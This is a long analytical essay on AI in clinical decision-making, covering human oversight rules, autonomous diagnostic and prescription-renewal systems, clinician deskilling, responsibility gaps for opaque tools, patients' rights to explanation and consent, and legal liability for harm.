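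People tend to remember the hunches that proved right, so stories like this can't show how often a hunch helps. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl accepted that such exceptions exist, but he warned that clinicians see them too often and overrule formulas that were right. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were substantially more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and the clinicians in at most 16%. Overruling a formula may still help in rare cases, but a clinician needs a way to tell which cases those are.

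Of the reasons to have a human make the final decision, accountability depends least on how accurate the AI is. *Beyond the Exam* argues that some clinical decisions must remain under human authority however well AI performs, because performing as well as a doctor doesn't make an AI accountable as a doctor is. A patient can ask a doctor to explain herself and can complain to a licensing board, which can stop her from practising, but nobody can do any of this to a program.

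But a doctor who signs off on a decision she had no real chance to check is poorly placed to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The argument therefore supports human control only if the human can exercise it.

### Policies and laws on human oversight

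At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. It wants doctors to have information they can understand and evaluate about an AI tool. It also opposes insurers using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a doctor's review to decide whether to pay for care. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that the AMA will seek laws requiring AI for diagnosis, prescribing and similar work to operate within a physician-led team.

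Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties, and for high-risk AI in medical devices they now begin on 2 August 2028.

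Article 14 doesn't require a doctor to approve every result. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The degree of oversight depends on the system's risks, setting and autonomy, so a hospital could comply by monitoring an autonomous tool and stopping it when necessary. The AMA's June policy seems to exclude this arrangement.

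### Authority that depends on performance

The AMA took a more flexible approach in October 2026, when it published a framework for agentic AI, which can carry out several steps of a task on its own. In the National Law Review, Kallur quotes its central principle: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, a clinic should first define what the AI will do and for which patients. It should then use the evidence that the AI can do this, and the consequences if it fails, to decide what the AI may do and how closely people must supervise it. Finally, it should assign responsibility according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

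The framework is not binding. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that industry groups are writing such guidance because there is no federal regulation of these agents. The framework is compatible with the June policy as long as no system has qualified to act alone. If one did, the June policy would still limit it to assisting a doctor, but the October principle would give no obvious reason for that limit.

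Some officials are already considering what an AI would have to do to earn the right to make the final medical decision. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, includes a possible licence for AI. A system would go through training that the FDA evaluates and then a "digital residency" that the state monitors. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March proposed model legislation to prevent independent licences for AI "providers".

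In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do these tasks better than doctors with AI, because doctors who try to correct its errors will introduce more errors than they remove. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their prediction that such systems will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that for now "physicians have to be in the loop".

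Several of the authors have a financial interest in autonomous AI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company. Another author, Vinod Khosla, founded Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. These ties are a good reason to look closely at the studies behind the prediction, though they don't make it wrong.

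### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

In *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors present the success of AI alone as a challenge to the "fundamental theorem" of informatics. Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, claimed only that a person with a computer does better than the same person without one, and most studies of medical AI support that claim. Emanuel and his co-authors instead compare the person with the computer to the computer alone.

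In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases based on real patients and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only ordinary sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors with GPT-4 therefore gave worse answers than the ones available to them.

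Other studies found that doctors made better use of the model. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that when a related team tested treatment decisions, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. The researchers then built a version of GPT-4 for joint diagnosis and varied whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. Doctors were right 85% of the time when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with ordinary sources. This suggests that teams can improve if someone designs how doctors and AI work together instead of just giving doctors a chatbot.

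In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This supports the argument in *JAMA*, although few of the experiments involved clinicians at work.

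The best counterexample is a Stockholm study in which Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. In their 2023 results, the AI alone would have found 246 cancers, two radiologists 250, and one radiologist with the AI 261. The radiologist and the AI each flagged some cancers that the other missed. Radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram before calling a woman back, so even the "AI alone" result included human judgement.

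The radiologists in that study looked at the mammograms themselves. In Goh's study, doctors and GPT-4 read the same written summary, and whoever wrote it had already decided which of the patient's symptoms mattered. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) warns that most comparisons of doctors with language models use simulated or written cases and don't establish safety in real care. Even if a model chooses the right drug in a written case, a real patient might not take it or recover. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the *JAMA* viewpoint, also urges caution, based on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

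### What happens to doctors' skills

Doctors need certain skills to check an AI system, and they may lose those skills by using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The centres began using AI to highlight possible polyps in late 2021. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

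| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a lower detection rate probably means that doctors missed more of them. In the study, published in August 2025, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) among 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

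The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may have caused the fall. The centres also did more colonoscopies after AI arrived, which may have left doctors more tired or rushed. In that period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than before AI arrived, so the patients may have changed too. A stronger study would assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then compare all the doctors when they work without it.

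Also in 2025, Raja-Elie Abdulnour and colleagues warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of a related danger, "never-skilling", in which a trainee who always has AI may never learn to do the task without it. A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect this, because the trainee has no earlier skill to lose.

Both sides use loss of skill as an argument. Supporters of human control want doctors to keep practising without AI so that they can still catch its errors. The *JAMA* paper argues that doctors' declining skills will widen AI's lead. If skills do decline, a hospital that relies on human review should test its reviewers regularly, just as it tests the software.

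### An eye test that no doctor reads

An *autonomous* system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. The FDA authorized the first such system for diagnosis, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), in April 2018. It checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

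Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the software in a trial of 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Experts at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to determine which patients had more than mild retinopathy. Of the 819 people whose results the team could analyse, 198 had it, and the software detected it in 173 of them. After adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, the software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had agreed in advance.

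Suppose the clinics test 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The software would correctly refer about 87 of them and wrongly refer about 84 of the other 900. A specialist would examine everyone it referred and correct the false alarms, but nobody would re-examine the 13 or so people it missed until their next test. The software therefore makes the final decision only when it clears someone. A yearly test is a reasonable safeguard because retinopathy usually develops slowly, but the same arrangement would be dangerous for a disease that can kill within days.

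LumineticsCore is also less opaque than many networks. It uses separate detectors for known signs of the disease, such as small bleeds, and combines their results. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. So someone can be answerable for a result even if no doctor has approved it, although a patient can't ask the company about her case as easily as she could ask her doctor.

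Autonomous systems may also reach people who would otherwise get no test. An emergency doctor who recently joined an AI company argues in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that for many Americans the alternative to AI is nothing, not a family doctor. A randomized trial of autonomous eye testing in 164 young people with diabetes supports this. Everyone offered the test during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months, so the rest got no protection from a specialist's judgment in that time.

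### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can take over part of a doctor's authority to prescribe. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has handled requests for 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of about 190 drugs. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists hypertension, diabetes and depression among the conditions these drugs treat. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting or changing a treatment and from handling controlled substances.

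The pilot has three phases:

- In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 patients.
- In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, review comes after the system has issued the prescription. Healthesystems reports that doctors will check every decision, whereas Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that it will sample 10%.
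- In phase three, doctors review only a sample.

Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so the AI was not yet acting alone. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The system referred 28% of cases to a doctor and recommended renewal in the other 72%. Reviewers agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals had not needed a doctor. Per 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 recommended renewals that the first reviewer would not have approved yet and 87 unnecessary referrals.

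Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and that 97% of the renewals the system recommended were approved by at least one of the two doctors. The state told its licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The state rated the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild, and by about the third month it had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

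The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though an independent evaluation has begun. The numbers are also too small to show that the system is safe. If it recommended one renewal each for 72% of the first 250 patients, it recommended 180 renewals. Even if none were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as about 1.7%. After 720 safe renewals in phase two, it could still be as high as about 0.4%. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it plans to measure most of them later.

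The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its main objection was that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, ask about side effects or check that the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by emphasizing that every prescription is reviewed in phase one and that the pilot must prove consistently safe before phase two begins. That answers the objection for now, but in later phases some patients will receive their drugs before any doctor has looked at the request.

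Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that once people have accepted a system, its maker may extend or change it with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, such as the injectable ones it left out for safety. Mello also found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures a patient. The state has since listed changes to clarify liability.

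### When a human check protects patients

Reviewers need enough time to consider each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors were approving decisions in batches, and a doctor's signature was almost no evidence that anyone had considered the patient's case.

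Even with enough time, reviewers find rare errors hard to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. As an AI system improves, its mistakes become rarer, and the people checking it may miss a larger share of them. Hospitals could insert known errors among the AI's results to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

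A reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the AI. In Utah, reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask a patient about fainting, the reviewer might see nothing wrong, and the two would agree because both lacked the same information. The high rate of agreement is therefore little evidence that such errors are rare. In May 2026 the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot, and officials later listed better record requirements among the pilot's improvements. Phoning a random sample of patients would be an even more independent check.

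Reviewers must also be free to reject the software's advice. A doctor who can accept it with one click, but must write a justification each time she overrules it, has a reason to accept it. She has another if she fears that a patient's lawyer will ask why she ignored a tool with a better record than hers. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who decline an AI's advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. A hospital can also count how often its reviewers reject the advice. If they never do, either the system is nearly perfect or the review isn't working. The hospital could find out which by inserting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

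These conditions are hard to meet for every case, so it matters which cases doctors review. Suppose an AI system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and doctors correct 40% of its mistakes but wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. If they review everything, they will fix eight mistakes and introduce about 29. If the system can pick out 100 uncertain cases that contain half of its mistakes, and doctors review only those, they will fix four mistakes and introduce about three.

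The gain is small, and it depends on the system reliably flagging the cases where it is uncertain. Doctors would see none of the ten mistakes it made with high confidence unless they also checked a random sample of the other 900 cases. Checking that sample would correct few errors directly, but it could show when the system had become too unreliable to run unsupervised.

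## What can a doctor justify to a patient when the machine gives no reasons?

A doctor may have good grounds to follow an opaque tool and still be unable to explain its advice to the patient. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a woman's routine breast scan, but the hospital's AI tool marks a small area in the left breast and recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. The woman asks why she needs the biopsy.

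### Reasons the doctor has and reasons she lacks

The radiologist can start with the tool's track record. Suppose the hospital has tested the tool on past patients and followed them long enough to learn who had cancer. In that test, the tool recommended 1,000 biopsies.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist also saw something | 288 | 412 | 700 |
| Radiologist saw nothing | 12 | 288 | 300 |
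| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of these women, 30% had cancer overall, but only 4% did when a radiologist saw nothing on the scan. The radiologist in this case has seen nothing, so she would mislead her patient by quoting the 30% figure. The 4% figure is based on 12 cancers among 300 women, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. A hospital that had measured only the tool's overall accuracy couldn't give the radiologist even this rough estimate.

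She can also explain the harm each kind of error could do. For every such woman whose biopsy found cancer, 24 others would have a biopsy they didn't need. A needle biopsy usually causes some pain and a few days of worry, while an untreated cancer may spread, so many women would probably agree to the biopsy. More might refuse if it required a general anaesthetic.

The tool's mark shows the radiologist where to put the needle, but not what in the scan led it to recommend a biopsy. If the patient mentions an old operation on that breast, the radiologist can't tell whether the tool mistook the scar for a tumour. If the tool had reported a cluster of calcium specks, she could have looked for them and judged whether they were a harmless kind. Without a reason to check, she has little basis for deciding whether this patient's risk is higher or lower than the group's 4%.

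The doctor can look for reasons of her own by ordering an ultrasound of the area the tool marked. A suspicious lump there would justify a biopsy whatever the tool had relied on. A pathologist would then examine the cells, so doctors could explain any later treatment. The missing reason matters more when a tool advises *against* a test, because the doctor may then gather no further evidence until the patient falls ill.

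### The responsibility gap

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his rates it benign with high confidence, so he defers to the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment came too late. Without the system, the radiologist would have followed his own correct opinion.

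Most philosophical accounts hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it, or were at fault for lacking that knowledge or control. The radiologist couldn't know that the system was wrong this time, and its makers couldn't have predicted this particular mistake. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to meet these conditions.

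*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which introduced the term, starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An owner who knows how a machine should behave can control it, so he is responsible for what happens. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Neither rule fits a machine that learns, because neither its owner nor its maker can predict everything it will do.

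One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers for a false alarm if they had done their best and everyone knew the system's limits. An expert could check every result, but the system was meant for places that have no expert. He also thinks statistics can't be used to settle who is responsible, because a good average doesn't guarantee that a machine will be right in a particular case. Giving up such machines seems unrealistic to him, so he concludes that society must find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

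His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning during use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. Many medical tools stay the same between updates, so the maker can at least test the version that hospitals will use. Nobody may be able to foresee *which* patients an opaque tool will get wrong, but tests can show roughly how many. That is enough to make somebody answerable for choosing to use the tool, even if nobody is to blame for the individual mistake.

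### Answering for the decision to rely on the tool

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom Lang and colleagues discuss, holds that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the outcome. If hospital staff use a program to run a weighted lottery for scarce treatment, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard. By the same reasoning, the radiologist is responsible for the missed cancer because he chose to defer to the system.

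Lang and colleagues object that the two cases differ. The staff had already decided to hold a lottery and left only the draw to the program. The radiologist was still making up his mind, and he weighed his own opinion against the output of a system with a better record. In real hospitals, several experts often share high-risk decisions. Lang and colleagues find it strange that the radiologist should bear all the blame for a joint decision just because a machine can't bear any.

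Di Nucci seems right about what the radiologist must justify, but not about how much blame the radiologist deserves. The radiologist should be able to show that he knew how often the system was right when it disagreed with radiologists. A patient could reasonably blame him for not finding out. But if he did find out, and the system was right more often than the radiologists in those cases, he made a sound decision that turned out badly. Blaming him for that might lead other radiologists to ignore a tool that is usually right. Yet if nobody is to blame, nobody has to explain the error to the patient's family, compensate them or prevent it from happening again.

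Some philosophers deny that anything is missing in such a case. They argue that if the tool makes no more errors than medical standards allow, nobody has done anything wrong, just as nobody is usually to blame for a rare allergic reaction to a drug. Lang and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the point in dispute, that meeting the accepted standard makes relying on the tool morally permissible.

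### Sharing responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues want the people who make and use an opaque tool to agree to take responsibility for its errors, even errors that aren't their fault. They call this "shared responsibilization". They identify four gaps in responsibility and assign each to the people whose ordinary work is closest to it.

| Gap | What somebody should do | Who should take it on |
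|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee where and for whom the tool will go wrong, and prevent harm | Maker |
| Explanatory | Tell the patient how or why the tool reached its advice | Hospital and clinicians |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for harm and make amends | Hospital and clinicians |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Maker |

Lang and colleagues illustrate the corrective duty with a New York hospital that sent home a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then changed its discharge policy and added checklists. They think it owed this to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. They argue that nobody can determine why a black box misread a particular scan or give it instructions for avoiding similar mistakes. This is too pessimistic, since DeGrave and colleagues did trace some of their X-ray networks' errors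 to the markers on the images. But that took a team of researchers, and such investigations won't always succeed.

Lang and colleagues argue that the people involved should take responsibility for an error even if it isn't their fault, because the makers and the hospital chose to introduce the tool knowing that nobody would be able to explain its errors. Taking responsibility would be what the philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls "forced supererogation", which means doing more than duty requires when the only alternative, in this case refusing responsibility, is wrong but blameless. In the case of the missed cancer, the radiologist would admit that his reliance on the system had caused grave harm, and apologize. The hospital might help with the costs, and the makers would use the error to improve the system.

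This would give patients someone to turn to, but it wouldn't close the explanatory gap. Lang and colleagues identify these gaps using the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. A clinician who accepts the duty to explain the tool's advice can still explain only why she relied on it.

The arrangement is also voluntary. Under Lang and colleagues' argument, a company that refused its share would act wrongly but wouldn't deserve blame, so a hospital would need a contract or a law to make it accept that share. They don't specify what such a law would require.

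### Do doctors explain themselves any better?

The woman's question might be hard to answer even in a hospital without AI. A radiologist who thinks a shadow looks wrong may not know what made her think so. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People often misjudge what drove their own decisions and invent reasons afterwards. A bank employee may sincerely cite an applicant's finances when the applicant's smart clothes influenced him more. Yet in 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

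Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but think it should require only the kind of reasons that people give one another. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, her friends understand her decision without hearing about her neurons. For an algorithm, the equivalent might be a list of the factors that most influenced the result, or of the changes that would have altered it.

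People may also overestimate how well they understand human experts. Researchers whose work is described in The Psychologist argue that society could lose out by holding accurate algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine adds that the argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard under which people should be able to explain more about how an algorithm decides than about how another person does. They start with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software had pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. Someone could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high, but an investigator also needs to know that the design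 relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh justify the double standard by pointing out that engineers can change a program more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they think people bear more responsibility for how an algorithm decides.

They also argue that some networks have no reasons of the everyday kind. Suppose that a network for recognizing dogs relies on a combination of pixel values such as

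x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Nobody knows how to translate the computation inside an image-recognition network into a belief about dogs. A test might show that the network would have changed its answer if one pixel had been blue, but the same pixel might make no difference in the next picture. A simpler explanation might be easy to understand but misdescribe how the network reaches its answers. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have to fall back on explaining the design of such networks.

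These arguments justify asking more of a tool's makers than of its users. Makers can say where the training data came from and what the tool learned to predict. That information alone would have given people reason to suspect the COVID-19 networks, whose X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. But it would do little to answer the woman's question about her scan.

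The tool gives no reason that a second radiologist could check, so its advice doesn't meet even the modest standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose. A radiologist's hunch doesn't meet it either, and the patient may have less evidence for trusting it, because the hospital probably hasn't counted how often that radiologist's hunches were right.

### What patients must know before they consent

A doctor needs the woman's informed consent before the biopsy, so consent law affects how much the doctor must tell her about the tool. Many US courts follow *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case, and require doctors to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

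*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a Note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the *Canterbury* standard should cover AI. In its opening example, a doctor tells a patient that an MRI scan shows no tumour and signs the report, but doesn't mention that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. Courts already accept that patients may care who makes a medical judgement, for instance when another surgeon takes over an operation or an outside service reads a scan. Rodriguez proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule" that would require doctors to tell patients when AI has become a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would not have to explain how the tool works, and patients would have no right to veto its use or insist on a human-only diagnosis.

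Rodriguez says that current law would not have required the doctor in the MRI example to mention the algorithm, but since September 2025 Texas has required doctors to tell patients about AI they use for diagnosis.

In the biopsy case, the radiologist could hardly hide her use of the tool, because she has no other reason to recommend the procedure. A disclosure rule would matter more when a tool clears a patient, or when it moves a scan to the back of the queue without the patient's knowledge. It is unclear whether sorting scans makes AI a meaningful participant, but a patient would probably think so if her scan showed cancer and the sorting left it unread for three weeks.

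Knowing that a doctor used AI also doesn't help a patient choose unless she knows how reliable the AI is. The 4% figure helps the woman more than a form saying that the hospital uses AI. A rule could require doctors to disclose the tool's part in the decision and its record in similar cases, where one exists.

Some philosophers think consent requires more than this. Ryan Felder, whom Lang and colleagues cite, points out that if patients have a right to hear how their doctors reached a diagnosis, using an opaque tool can violate that right. Müller raises a similar problem about personal data, because people can't give informed consent to its use if nobody knows what an analysis might reveal. The biopsy seems different because the woman can learn its risks, the tool's record and that nobody knows what the tool detected. That may be enough for her to make an informed choice, much as patients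 can agree to take a drug whose mechanism is unknown. But she can't make an informed choice if her doctor makes up a reason to reassure her.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score, told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should also receive the formula and her value for each factor.

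The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The algorithm alone would not be intelligible enough. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

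This right may not help the woman with the breast scan, because it covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" and her radiologist makes up her own mind. But according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a doctor who always followed a tool's advice, but this is uncertain because SCHUFA was about contracts. If a medical system makes decisions with significant effects without a clinician, the GDPR allows it to use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, in either case with suitable safeguards.

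The Austrian dispute was also about secrecy rather than complexity, because the court's expert assumed that Dun & Bradstreet had a formula it could disclose. A hospital can say which scan its network analysed, but there may be nobody who can describe the principles the network applied. The Court's suggestion about changing the data works for a simple risk score, because the hospital can run it again with a different age or blood pressure. For a scan, it might only show that the advice would change if some pixels were darker, which would mean little to the patient.

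Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. It covers people who are significantly affected by a decision an organization made using certain high-risk AI systems, and who believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires the organization to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A hospital could probably do this without knowing how the system works inside. BEUC, a European consumer organization that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must also enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For a medical tool, that would probably mean disclosing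 its track record.

Few patients are likely to benefit. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of July 2026, limits the right to the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, that list included systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that set health insurance prices and systems that triage emergency patients. The Act also treats many diagnostic tools as high-risk, but it covers them as medical devices in a different annex. The research programme AlgoSoc adds that Article 86 applies only where people have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. A patient whom an emergency triage system ranked too low might therefore be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, but the woman with the breast scan probably could not and would have to rely on her country's rules on informed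 consent.

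## Who is legally liable when an opaque tool harms a patient?

A patient harmed by an AI tool may be able to sue the doctor who used it, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it. To win against any of them, she must prove more than that the tool was wrong, and the tool's opacity makes this harder in some claims than in others. Courts have decided very few such cases, so lawyers have to rely on older malpractice and product law and on experiments with mock jurors.

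### What the patient has to prove

Suppose an AI tool finds nothing on a man's chest scan, the radiologist agrees, and a lung cancer grows for another year before anyone notices it.

To win against the radiologist, the man usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that she fell below the *standard of care*, what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and that this caused his injury. If another radiologist testifies that the tumour was plain to see, the tool's opacity hardly matters. It matters more if the tumour was faint and the radiologist says she relied on the tool. If the tool gave no reasons, an expert can't say whether she should have spotted a flaw in them, only whether a competent doctor would have relied on a tool with its track record. Courts have yet to settle how good that record must be.

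Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness, because the cancer might have killed the man anyway. Suppose 40% of patients survive if doctors find the cancer at the time of the scan, but only 10% if they find it a year later. Under the traditional rule, his family must show that an earlier diagnosis would more likely than not have saved him, and a 40% chance isn't enough. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, note that France, Italy and many US states also compensate patients for a "loss of chance". If full damages were €1 million, a court might award €300,000 for the 30 percentage points he lost.

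A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence, or for its own if it chose, tested or maintained the tool badly. In some countries patients can also sue the hospital for breach of contract. Wei and colleagues explain that contract law typically presumes fault, so the hospital must show it was careful. Patients often have longer to sue for breach of contract than for negligence, which helps when an illness takes years to appear. In Italy they have ten years instead of five.

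Opacity is less of an obstacle here, because the man can ask what tests the hospital ran and what it did about the results. Some hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. Any that did so without testing it on their own patients would find it hard to show that they had been careful.

Bringing a claim under product liability law doesn't always remove the need to prove carelessness. In 2024 Alabama's top court let a man bring product liability claims against the hospital where his wife had died after a contaminated infusion, but he still had to show that the hospital had breached the standard of care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024).

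Patients usually sue the maker under product liability law. They often don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. US law traditionally recognizes defects in manufacturing, in design and in the information supplied with a product. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a manufacturing defect is unlikely, and the man would probably have to challenge the design or the warnings. For a design defect, many US states require proof that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. This is harder to prove for a neural network than for a leaking fuel tank, because an expert might have to train another version and show that it finds the tumour, using data that the maker is unlikely to hand over willingly.

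A mistake doesn't necessarily mean the tool is defective. A tool with an advertised sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten even when it works as promised. A miss would be four times as likely if the true sensitivity were 60%, but a single miss is still weak evidence that the tool falls short of its advertised sensitivity. The man needs the tool's results on many patients like him, which could show that it performs worse than its maker claimed even if nobody can explain how the network works.

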